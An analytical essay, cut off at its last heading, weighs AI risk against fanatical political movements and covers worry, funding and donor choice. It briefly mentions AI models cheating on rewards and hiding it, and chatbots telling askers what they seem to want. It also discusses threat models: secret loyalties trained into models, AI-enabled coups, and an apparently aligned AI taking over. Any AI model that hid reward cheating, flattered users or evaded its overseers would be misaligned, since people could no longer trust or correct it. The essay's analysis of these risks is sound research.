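Comparing a figure for AI from one poll with a figure for politics from another is risky. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41 per cent of Americans in March 2026 were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Opinion probably did not move that far in six months. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 50 per cent in June 2025 and 52 per cent a year later, a change small enough to be due to chance. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the YouGov and Quinnipiac figures.

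Both polls found more worry about harm done by people than about extinction. In the March poll, 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 76 per cent about its effect on government surveillance. The Quinnipiac University Poll found much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Extinction warnings do not appear to have crowded out these concerns.

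### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

The claim that it does became common in 2023, after several hundred AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction a global priority would divert attention from mass surveillance, disinformation and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers.

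Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People and institutions have limited attention, money and time. Governments pass only so many laws a year.
2. Warnings about extinction take up some of these resources.
3. Those resources would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. Present harms deserve them more, because extinction caused by AI is very unlikely.

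The third step holds only if a person's total concern is more or less fixed. If a warning about AI takeover made someone worry more in total, they could worry about takeover without worrying less about present harms. The warning could even increase concern about present harms by interesting people in AI who had previously ignored it.

The fourth step assumes the answer to the question that divides the two sides. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) suggests that the quarrel stems from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape control. Someone who accepts Paul Christiano's 10 per cent chance of a takeover next year would hardly call the subject a distraction, and might say that present harms are distracting people from the takeover. So the claim that AI is a distraction can't show that AI deserves a lower rank, only what goes wrong if it is already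 ranked too high.

In another version of the argument, talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both links. ChatGPT's release may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and more investment does not necessarily lead people to neglect present harms.

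### What happened when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Everyone then rated various harms.

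As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The next table compares ratings of present harms between people who saw these headlines and the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
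| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction talk were a distraction, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results to allow for flukes. After that adjustment, only the +0.18 is statistically significant, though the −0.42 narrowly misses the usual threshold (P = 0.051, against 0.05). The larger Study 3, which was partly meant to check that fall, found a small rise instead. The average of the two results is a fall of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

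*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others. The rise in Study 1 fits this view. Someone who has just read that AI could escape its makers' control may find it easier to believe that it could also spread lies. However, the evidence for this is weak, because the later rises could all be due to chance.

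These experiments are good evidence that one worry does not quickly replace another. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five items and answered straight away. Participants could also rate every harm as high as they liked, but someone who gives both extinction and surveillance a 9 may have time to write to a politician about only one.

### Is there a "finite pool of worry"?

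Long before the quarrel about AI, psychologists including Elke Weber, who studies how people respond to climate change, used the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern. In an early study that seemed to support it, farmers in Argentina grew less worried about politics as they grew more worried about the climate, although the political risks had not changed.

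The pandemic provided a much larger test of whether people have a fixed amount of worry. If they do, fear of Covid should have reduced fear of climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British adults in 2019 and again in June 2020, and found that concern about climate change had not declined. Weber herself later worked with Matthew Sisco and others on a study that found little sign of a limit on worry, but did find a limit on attention. People gave climate change less attention as they turned to the pandemic, but did not become less worried about it.

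The Munich Security Index also fits badly with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. If the total were fixed, higher scores for some risks should come with lower scores for others. But Americans rated 23 of the 32 risks as more serious than they had a year earlier, while Canadians rated nearly all of them as less serious. Total worry evidently rises and falls, at least as people report it in surveys.

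### Did attention move after the 2023 warnings?

If attention is more limited than worry, people's searches and governments' actions are better tests of whether one fear crowds out another than what people say worries them. Google searches for well-known critics of biased AI, and for organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, were about as common or more common during and after the burst of coverage of extinction risk in spring 2023 than before it. Interest in copyright may have fallen slightly. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so searches for the critics might have risen even faster without the talk of extinction.

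Governments differed in how much attention they gave to dangers other than catastrophe. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said they had chosen dangers that need international action and that existing bodies were already handling the others, which is a reasonable way to plan a summit.

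Extinction does not dominate the news, either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed news coverage of AI in 27 countries and sorted the risks it mentioned into six groups. Societal risks came first and existential risks fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign groups, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, such warnings probably don't draw much concern away from other dangers.

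### Evidence on AI against politics

Nearly all of this research compares one harm from AI with another, or Covid with climate change. Surveillance and disinformation are partly political, but a person could worry about both without ever thinking about a fanatical party or a coup. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other societal issues were, which might have helped answer the question, but they report no result for it in their main article.

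The polls offer some indirect evidence that fear of AI has not pushed political threats down the rankings, though it may have kept them from climbing further. In the G7 rankings, AI climbed 12 places between 2021 and 2025, and the breakdown of democracy, political violence and polarisation climbed too. A risk can climb in a ranking only if others fall, and those that fell included a future pandemic, by 18 places, and food shortages, by seven.

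In the US, Democrats are more worried than Republicans about both AI and democracy, which also suggests that fear of AI doesn't displace fear for democracy. If it did, the people most worried about AI should be among the least worried about democracy. But this evidence compares groups in separate polls, so some individual Democrats may still have swapped one worry for the other. An experiment could test this directly by showing some participants stories about AI takeover, then asking all participants about extremism and the decline of democracy. It should also test the reverse, since alarm about a political movement might equally distract people from AI.

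### Money, staff and parliamentary time

A legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, even if public worry can grow without limit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly notes that the headline experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Efforts to counter political dangers could lose funding even if people stayed just as worried about those dangers. Suppose an agency divides $90 million in proportion to public concern, and the public rates its concern about AI at 5 and about extremism at 10. Work against extremism gets $60 million. If concern about AI then doubles to 10 and concern about extremism stays the same, that work gets only $45 million. A survey would show no drop in concern about extremism, but a youth worker who persuades recruits to leave a violent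 group might lose their job.

How much work on AI takes away from work on political dangers depends on whose budget pays for it. An engineer who tests AI models for dangerous abilities would probably not otherwise have worked on extremism, and a technology ministry that hires the engineer takes nothing from the police. But an interior ministry does reduce its work on political dangers if it moves analysts from violent groups to AI-assisted cyber-attacks, as does a parliament that uses weeks set aside for election law to debate an AI bill. Budgets, staff lists and parliamentary timetables are therefore better places to look for evidence of distraction than opinion polls.

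## What does a ranking mean if each danger makes the other worse?

Work on AI and work on extremism may compete for money, but the two dangers often overlap. If a fanatical party used AI to stay in power for a thousand years, the disaster would be both an AI disaster and a political one, and a ranking of AI against political movements would have no obvious place for it. The dangers could combine if a leader used an obedient AI, if an ideology entered an AI through its training, or if AI weakened people's control over their own institutions until a tyranny became easy to set up.

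### Obedient AI in the hands of fanatics

Much AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what the people in charge of them want. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) argues that the worst futures could come about if this research succeeds and the people in charge are fanatics. A misaligned AI might kill everyone because they were in its way, but it would usually have no reason to make them suffer. A fanatic may want his enemies to suffer, and an AI that does what he wants could keep them alive for that purpose.

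In their survey on eternal punishment, Althaus and co-authors also tested two statements similar to the one about creating hell. As before, the table counts only people who agreed with a statement, wanted the pain to last for ever and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

| Statement | US, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
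| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

People who wanted to create hell were somewhat more likely to hold fanatical attitudes, such as the belief that some texts or traditions are always right. The correlations were moderate, ranging from 0.26 to 0.37.

The data are poor, as Althaus and co-authors admit. They questioned 3,082 people online but kept only 1,084, excluding people who failed attention checks, badly contradicted themselves, or were unsuitable for other reasons. In Pakistan they kept 13 per cent. Of those, 51 per cent wanted to create hell, but only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions, so many either answered carelessly or did not mean what the first answer suggests. Someone rushing through a paid survey may have thought the question was whether they disliked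 evil people.

Sincerely answering yes in a survey is still very different from building a torture chamber. Althaus and co-authors reply that a powerful AI could make it easier to act on that answer, because its owner would only have to say what he wanted. This is a fair point, but it applies only to the very few people who might ever own such an AI, and we learn little about them from the survey.

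An AI could be designed to follow the wishes its user would have after learning more and thinking longer, but Althaus and co-authors doubt that a fanatic's wishes would then stop being fanatical. Many fanatics want to become more devout and do not want to learn anything that might change their minds. Some even try to make the facts fit their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make religious predictions come true. Developers could instead give the AI fixed principles that no user can override, which would help if sensible people wrote them, but a fanatical government would write its own.

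The points above concern how bad the outcome would be. Althaus and co-authors are more hopeful about how likely it is, and they expect fanaticism to lose more often than it wins. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and the most fanatical regimes have almost no chance of catching up on their own. Dogma also leads to bad science. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme suffered partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But a fanatical regime could steal a finished AI, and a fanatical group inside a leading country might be able to get one without stealing it.

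### Seizing power with AI, and keeping it

Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers to follow illegal orders and officials to keep working afterwards, and any of them can refuse. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, describe how AI could remove the need for these people. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Staff at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty might then spread to every ministry and army that bought the model. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers on a scale that no opponent could match.

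An ambitious general or company boss could attempt one of these plots without being a fanatic. Althaus and co-authors think fanatics are somewhat more likely to try, since most fanatics who have ruled a country, including Lenin, Mao and Iran's revolutionaries, came to power through a coup or revolution. They think fanaticism matters more after a takeover, because an ordinary usurper would probably keep some concern for other people.

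AI would also help the winners stay. Popular protest has brought down many governments, but not the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A regime with advanced AI could have less to fear from each of these:

- **Resistance.** AI could read everyone's messages and find organisers early, and armed machines would not refuse to fire on a crowd.
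- **Rivals.** A general who wants to replace the leader needs troops, and the troops might be machines loyal to the leader. Foreign rivals might stay away for the reason they leave North Korea alone. Its economy is tiny, but its weapons would make an invasion terribly costly.
- **Succession.** An AI could go on enforcing the founder's aims after the founder's death. Althaus and co-authors also mention much longer lives or a computer copy of the dictator's brain, which are far more speculative.

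The regime would still need electricity and advanced chips, and very few countries can make those chips, so a blockade might weaken it in time. It would also have to trust its AI completely, because a plotter who hands an army to AI systems has removed the people who could have stopped those systems. The same coup could end in the plotter's tyranny if the AI is intent-aligned, or in an AI takeover if it only seemed to be, and people might not know which until it was over.

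Davidson and colleagues suggest inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties, improving security, widening access to the strongest models, and setting rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups. Most of these measures would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, though wider access could make other kinds of misuse easier.

A movement can make an AI disaster more likely even if it never controls an AI. Fanatics tend to overrate their chances of victory and treat compromise as betrayal, which makes wars more likely. Governments at war, or expecting one, would probably rush their AI projects and test them less. They would also find it harder to agree on limits on AI with an enemy they do not trust.

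### Can an AI have a dangerous ideology?

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, worries about the politics of the AI itself. According to Speak AI's *#2404*, a transcript of his October 2025 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he said that people do not appreciate the danger of programming the "woke mind virus" into AI. "Woke" is now a mostly hostile word for left-wing views about race, gender and identity. AM 570 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning* has him calling this the biggest danger to humanity, which is stronger than his words to Rogan. His argument is roughly this:

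1. AI systems learn from an internet full of woke material, and the people who grade their answers add more.
2. A system may come to treat one woke value, such as never misgendering anyone (referring to them as the wrong gender), as more important than everything else.
3. If it became powerful enough, it could work out that nobody can misgender anyone once everybody is dead.
4. It would then kill everybody.

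Musk's evidence for the second step is that Google's chatbot Gemini once rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, as worse than nuclear war. The Daily Dot describes a slightly different question, whether Gemini would misgender Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini and Grok both answered no.

#### Evidence of political bias

Musk is right that many chatbots lean left. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-played situations, such as a union drive at work. Other AI models scored the answers from −100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing). Seven of the eight averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its answers varied so much that this slight rightward lean could be chance. The judging models gave a deliberately balanced answer about +15, so part of the apparent left lean comes from the scoring.

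*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with those of actual parties and similarly found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-conservative parties. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages with 300 variations of a political questionnaire. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, instructions and answer format each strongly affected the results.

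The person asking makes a large difference too. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree. They changed only what the asker said about himself or herself, and counted how often each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats:

| What the asker said | Answers closer to Democrats' |
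|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

With no introduction, the models usually guessed that the asker was a researcher or pollster. On a smaller set of questions, they said 75 per cent of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Part of the left-wing lean may therefore come from giving the answer they expect the asker to want. The models were already near the left-hand end, which may explain why the Democratic introduction moved them so much less.

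Other AI systems have shown different politics. Althaus and co-authors note that in July 2025 Grok produced extreme antisemitic and racist statements and called itself "MechaHitler", and that the Chinese model DeepSeek censors some subjects in line with Communist Party propaganda.

#### From bias to catastrophe

None of this is evidence that an AI would kill people because of its political bias. It would do so only if the bias were a fixed goal that it acted on and that outranked human life. A model that gives conservative answers when a conservative asks does not seem to have a fixed political goal.

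The finding closest to Musk's fear concerns the value of lives. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred from many forced choices how models trade one outcome against another. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. This is disturbing, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries shift with the setting in which people use the models, which makes it doubtful that such rankings are fixed.

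Musk has another version of the argument, in which the danger comes from making AI dishonest. He told Patel in February 2026 that if developers force an AI to say things it does not believe, "you can make it go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the fictional murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Patel objected that the problem is wider than politics, because developers reward AI systems for solving puzzles, and a system can earn the reward by cheating and hiding it. Patel also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists were truthful about physics while serving terrible governments, so a truth-seeking AI is not necessarily kind.

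Musk's remaining point is that a very powerful AI with one badly chosen supreme goal could kill everyone. This is the usual argument for fearing misaligned AI. It applies equally whether the goal is racial purity, obedience to a holy book or making as many paper clips as possible, so it gives no reason to think left-wing goals are more dangerous than others.

AI's tendency to agree with users may be the more practical danger, because it could strengthen the existing beliefs of a jihadist, a neo-Nazi or a violent revolutionary. But AI can also weaken such convictions. In one experiment, GPT-4 talked even firm believers out of some of their conspiracy theories. Which effect an AI has depends on how its developers train it, and a government that controls the developers can insist on its own ideology.

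### When institutions stop needing people

AI could also help tyranny without anyone seizing power or training an AI to hold extreme views. Kulveit and colleagues start by noting that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms make coffee that people like, for example, because people have wages to spend on it.

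If AI does most work more cheaply than people, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. People earn less and have less power to strike or boycott. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think, just when AI gives it better tools for influencing them. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, partly because the companies that gain can spend their profits on lobbying. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the harsher one, people can no longer afford to live because AI firms outbid them for land and energy.

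This path can lead to political catastrophe at several points. People who lose their jobs and status may turn to extremists, as many Germans did in the slump after 1929. The Nazis and Communists together won 13 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 56 per cent in 1933. A movement that then took over a state funded by AI would hardly need the public's consent.

People might keep their influence even if they lost their jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy. If AI systems are intent-aligned, citizens could also use them to notice that they were losing influence and organise against it, and shareholders could order their companies' systems to keep serving human customers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners rely on workers who share their interests, that Norway was a democracy before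 it found oil, and that most Norwegians still work and pay tax. They also think making each AI obey its owner is not enough, because the owner is under the same pressure to compete.

The objection seems strong against the claim that the loss of influence would be permanent everywhere, since some countries have good institutions and time to adapt. It is weaker for countries that are already badly governed, where the need for workers and taxpayers may be the main restraint on rulers.

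### Counting a catastrophe that has two causes

When a gas leak and a spark together cause an explosion, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the explosion was due to the gas. Without either one, there would have been no explosion. An AI-enabled tyranny can be like that. Suppose the chances of catastrophe this century are as follows, and that no more than one of these catastrophes can happen:

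| Catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| Caused by AI, without any movement | 3% |
| Needs both AI and a movement | 2% |
| Caused by a movement, without AI | 0.5% |
| Total | 5.5% |

AI plays a part in 5 per cent (3 + 2) and movements in 2.5 per cent (0.5 + 2). Those figures add up to 7.5 per cent, more than the total risk of 5.5 per cent, because both include the shared 2 per cent. A newspaper could correctly report that AI is involved in 91 per cent of the danger and movements in 45 per cent, but readers couldn't treat these as shares of the blame, because they add up to 136 per cent.

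The shares add up if we assign half of the shared risk to each cause, which gives 4 per cent for AI and 1.5 per cent for movements. But the even split is only a convention, since nothing about an AI-enabled coup shows that AI accounts for half of the risk.

It makes more sense to ask how much the risk would fall if one cause were removed. Without AI, only the 0.5 per cent would remain, a fall of 5 percentage points. Without dangerous movements, 3 per cent would remain, a fall of 2.5 points. AI therefore ranks first. The two falls cannot be added, because removing both causes would cut the risk by 5.5 points, not 7.5. Removing either cause prevents the catastrophes that need both, so removing the other as well does less good than it would have done alone.

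The shared risk counts equally for both causes, so it never decides which ranks first. AI ranks first in this example only because the risk from AI alone, 3 per cent, is larger than the risk from movements alone, 0.5 per cent. But the larger the shared risk, the less the ranking matters. If the shared risk were 20 per cent instead of 2, removing AI would cut the total risk by 23 percentage points and removing movements would cut it by 20.5, which is almost as much. People who think most catastrophes would need both causes therefore have little reason to argue about which is worse.

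The sums also assume that removing one cause leaves the other risks unchanged, which may be false. Suppose researchers found a way to make every AI intent-aligned, and this removed the whole 3 per cent. If obedient AI were also more useful to fanatics, and raised the shared risk from 2 to 3 per cent, the total would fall to 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5. If a world authority banned advanced AI, only the 0.5 per cent risk that doesn't involve AI would remain, but that risk would rise if Thiel and Caplan are right that such an authority makes tyranny more likely. The ban would still reduce the total risk unless it raised the chance of a tyranny without AI above 5.5 per cent.

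## Should the "apples and oranges" objection change what people work on?

A donor has to choose between programmes, and the next dollar can do less good when spent on the larger danger, because other people already spend heavily on it or because nobody knows how to reduce it. So even if AI and political movements are too different to rank as dangers, a donor may still be able to tell which of two grants would do more good.

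### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

A common way to estimate the good an extra dollar would do is to multiply three ratios. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them roughly as follows:

- **Scale:** how much good it would do to solve the problem
- **Solvability:** what share of the problem people would solve by doubling the effort that goes directly into it
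- **Neglectedness:** how little effort already goes into it, and so how large an increase an extra dollar makes

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

In the next example, one danger is twice as large as the other, but the world already spends twenty times as much on it.

| | Larger danger | Smaller danger |
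|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 5% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share solved by an extra $1 million | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths averted | 10 | 100 |

The extra million does ten times as much good against the smaller danger. The larger danger would be the better choice only if doubling the spending on it would solve more than half of it.

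Under 80,000 Hours' scoring system, the two dangers in the table would be too close to call, even with a tenfold difference between them. Each tenfold difference is worth two points, and a gap of three points or fewer, which is a factor of up to about 30, counts as a close call.

### How neglected is each danger?

For political dangers, the amount of existing effort depends heavily on what counts as effort.

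| What counts | Spending per year |
|---|---|
| AI alignment and control | up to about $1 billion |
| Work related to stable totalitarianism | $10 million to $100 million |
| The same, plus NATO's military budgets | about $1.2 trillion |

The AI figure is a rough upper estimate from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. The same guide gives a September 2025 count of about 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, and says only tens work directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. The other two figures come from Stephen Clare's article for 80,000 Hours, and the military one is for 2023.

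Preventing stable totalitarianism gets between a hundredth and a tenth as much money as AI alignment and control if NATO's spending is left out, and 1,200 times as much if it is included. The case for including it is that foreign armies have ended several totalitarian regimes, and NATO's members have strong reasons to resist a dictator who tries to dominate the world. The case for leaving it out is that conventional weapons can't detect a secret loyalty in an AI model, and Clare thinks hardly any of these institutions are watching for the technological breakthroughs that could make a tyranny permanent.

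80,000 Hours counts only the resources that people intentionally spend on solving a problem, because it found counting accidental help impractical. It accounts for that help when it assesses solvability. If armies have already done the easy work, doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem. This is reasonable as long as people remember the correction. A careless donor could see the small budget, conclude that the problem is neglected, and assume that progress will be as easy as on a problem nobody has worked on.

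*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* suggests that it may be better to ask how much money goes to a particular remedy than how much goes to the whole problem. A donor who wants to pay for inspections of military AI would then count the existing inspectors and ignore spending on tanks.

People also work against each other. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate campaigners, some of whom promote nuclear power while others oppose it. Their efforts may cancel out, yet all their spending makes the problem look less neglected. Political movements are a harder case because when left-wing groups spend money on fighting the far right, their supporters see it as prevention, but someone who fears the far left may see it as part of the danger.

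### Is the method any use?

*Against neglectedness* also objects that the middle terms in the formula cancel out, so a donor might as well estimate the good done per dollar directly. 80,000 Hours replies that direct estimates are extremely hard for political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Most work on AI and tyranny is one or the other. But 80,000 Hours also says solvability is usually the hardest factor to score, so splitting the estimate into factors still leaves guesswork.

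A more serious objection is that neglectedness matters only if later dollars do less good than earlier ones. Some problems bring no benefit until they are fully solved. If an AI is safe only when its goals are exactly right, the last year of research may be worth as much as the first, and a crowded field is no reason to stay away. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as certainly solving a tenth of it, so it can treat each year of work as raising the chance of a full solution. That accounts for all-or-nothing problems, but it does not show that later years raise the chance by less. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are normal, which is probably true of most fields but needs checking in each one.

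80,000 Hours has dropped numerical scores from its list of problems. Arden, its website director at the time, explained that the scores made the list look more precise than it was and had not really determined the organization's views. Staff and outside advisers give their opinions, and one person decides how to combine them, without a formula. The method is still a useful checklist, but a donor shouldn't treat the resulting order as a measurement.

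### Choosing without a ranking

A donor who has done all this may still be unable to rank two programmes. Andersson and Herlitz describe a rule for such cases from the economist Amartya Sen, under which the donor rejects an option only if another available option is better, and may choose any of the rest.

Suppose a donor is choosing between three programmes that cost the same. One does AI safety research. The other two are exit programmes, which persuade recruits to leave violent groups. One persuades 200 a year and the other 150. Even if the donor can't rank AI research against either exit programme, they should rule out the weaker exit programme, because the stronger one achieves more for the same money. They may choose either of the remaining two.

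A similar rule works for ranges of probabilities. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes *maximality*, under which one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. A stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, allows only options that are best on at least one probability. Suppose that AI research scores 0 at the lowest chance of an AI disaster and 10 at the highest, the exit programme scores 10 and 0, and a compromise scores 4 throughout. Maximality allows the compromise because neither of the other options beats it at every probability, but E-admissibility rules it out because at least one of them scores 5 or more at each probability. A very cautious donor might still want the compromise, since it never scores 0.

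#### The money pump

Free choice can lead a donor to waste money. Suppose the donor turns down the strong exit programme and picks AI research. Someone then offers to move the grant to the weak exit programme, and the donor agrees, which the rule allows. The strong programme then offers to take over the grant for a fee of $10,000. The donor accepts because the strong programme is better than the weak one, and so pays $10,000 for an option that was free at the start.

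Andersson and Herlitz call this a weak kind of money-pump argument because the rule allowed the first two choices but did not require them, so the donor could have avoided the loss. One reply is that a rational donor makes a plan and keeps to it, though it is unclear why changing the plan would be irrational if every step is allowed. Another is that the donor should work backwards from the last offer, but this can rule out options that Sen's rule permits. Andersson and Herlitz think every solution so far has problems.

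The donor could stop this particular pump by keeping a record of rejected offers and refusing anything worse than one of them. This rule would exclude the weak exit programme at the second step. It makes today's choice depend on past ones, which may seem odd, but that is a much smaller drawback than inventing a ranking.

Breaking ties with a second criterion can also cause problems. Suppose the donor prefers less paperwork, and the weak exit programme has the least, followed by AI research and then the strong exit programme. Offered all three, the donor excludes the weak programme because the strong one is better, then picks AI research over the strong programme because it has less paperwork. Offered only AI research and the weak programme, the donor picks the weak programme. Removing the strong programme, which the donor would not have chosen anyway, changes the donor's choice.

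Governments may have a better way to break ties. Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, argues that when the criteria for sharing out health resources leave some options unranked, reasons that come from the decision process are suitable tiebreakers. Ministers could similarly exclude the clearly worse programmes and let a public process choose among the rest. That would give the choice some legitimacy, but a majority might use the process to label an unpopular minority a danger.

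#### Opaque sweetening

A donor can also face the coin-toss puzzle about two policies. Hare (2010) raised the puzzle in *Take the sugar*, and philosophers now call it opaque sweetening. Suppose two funds each offer to pass on the donor's million dollars, and the first will add $10,000 of its own. One fund supports AI research and the other works against extremism, but the donor has no idea which is which.

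The two answers are the same as before. A review of Hare's later book *The Limits of Kindness* calls comparing the overall chances *prospectism*, and this approach favours the first fund. *Deferentialism* means deferring to a better-informed version of oneself. That self still could not rank the two grants, so the donor may choose either.

In Andersson and Herlitz, Ryan Doody shows that the puzzle brings four attractive principles into conflict:

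1. Two options with the same possible outcomes and the same chances are equally good.
2. An option that turns out better in every case is better.
3. If X is better than Y, and Y is exactly as good as Z, then X is better than Z.
4. Nobody has to prefer an option that they know will not turn out better.

The first three principles require the donor to choose the first fund, while the fourth allows either. Anyone who accepts that some outcomes can't be ranked must give up at least one of them. Rabinowicz's argument about the coin toss is a reason to give up the fourth.

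Deferentialism is even less convincing when nothing is unknown. In the same book, Katie Steele gives an example about presents for twins that also works for a foundation with offices in Lagos and Jakarta. Under one plan, Lagos funds AI research and Jakarta works against extremism. The other plan swaps the causes and gives each office an extra $10,000. If the foundation looks at one city at a time, neither plan seems better. But if the work does equal good in both cities, the second plan funds the same two programmes and leaves $20,000 over. A foundation that can't rank the two causes should still compare whole budgets, since comparing them office by office can hide a clear improvement.

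### Dividing a budget between outlooks

A large funder can also avoid spending its whole budget according to one view. Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, divides its money between worldviews, which are sets of connected beliefs about values and evidence. For example, one worldview might give great weight to future generations, while another concentrates on people alive today. The funder spends each worldview's share of the budget on what looks best from that point of view, an approach it calls worldview diversification.

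One reason to do this is that a simple average favours whichever outlook has the largest numbers. A count of 100 billion future lives can outweigh every concern about present-day oppression, even if the donor seriously doubts that way of counting. A separate budget limits how much of the donor's money depends on one set of assumptions.

Diminishing returns are another reason to fund both causes. Suppose the first $5 million spent on either cause achieves 100 units of good and the next $5 million achieves 50. Splitting $10 million achieves 100 units in each cause, while giving it all to one achieves 150 in that cause. The split is better unless a unit in one cause is worth more than twice a unit in the other. This matters less for small donors, because in a field that already receives $1 billion a year, the second $5 million probably does about as much good as the first. 80,000 Hours therefore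 thinks that a large group should spread out over several problems, while an individual can focus on only one or two.

The shares are partly arbitrary because, like rankings, they depend on how dangers are grouped. If each outlook gets an equal share, work on AI gets half the money when the only other outlook is fear of tyranny, but a quarter when that fear is split into fears of the far right, the far left and religious fanatics. A donor can avoid this by matching each outlook's share to its plausibility, so that the three political outlooks divide one share between them. But nobody has a reliable way to decide whether that share should be 30 or 60 per cent.

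Separate budgets can also work against each other. The budget for one outlook might fund a campaign for a world AI authority, while the budget for an outlook that includes Thiel's and Caplan's fear of world government funds a campaign to stop it. By the standards of both outlooks, it would be better to drop these campaigns and fund work that both support.

### Measures that help against both dangers

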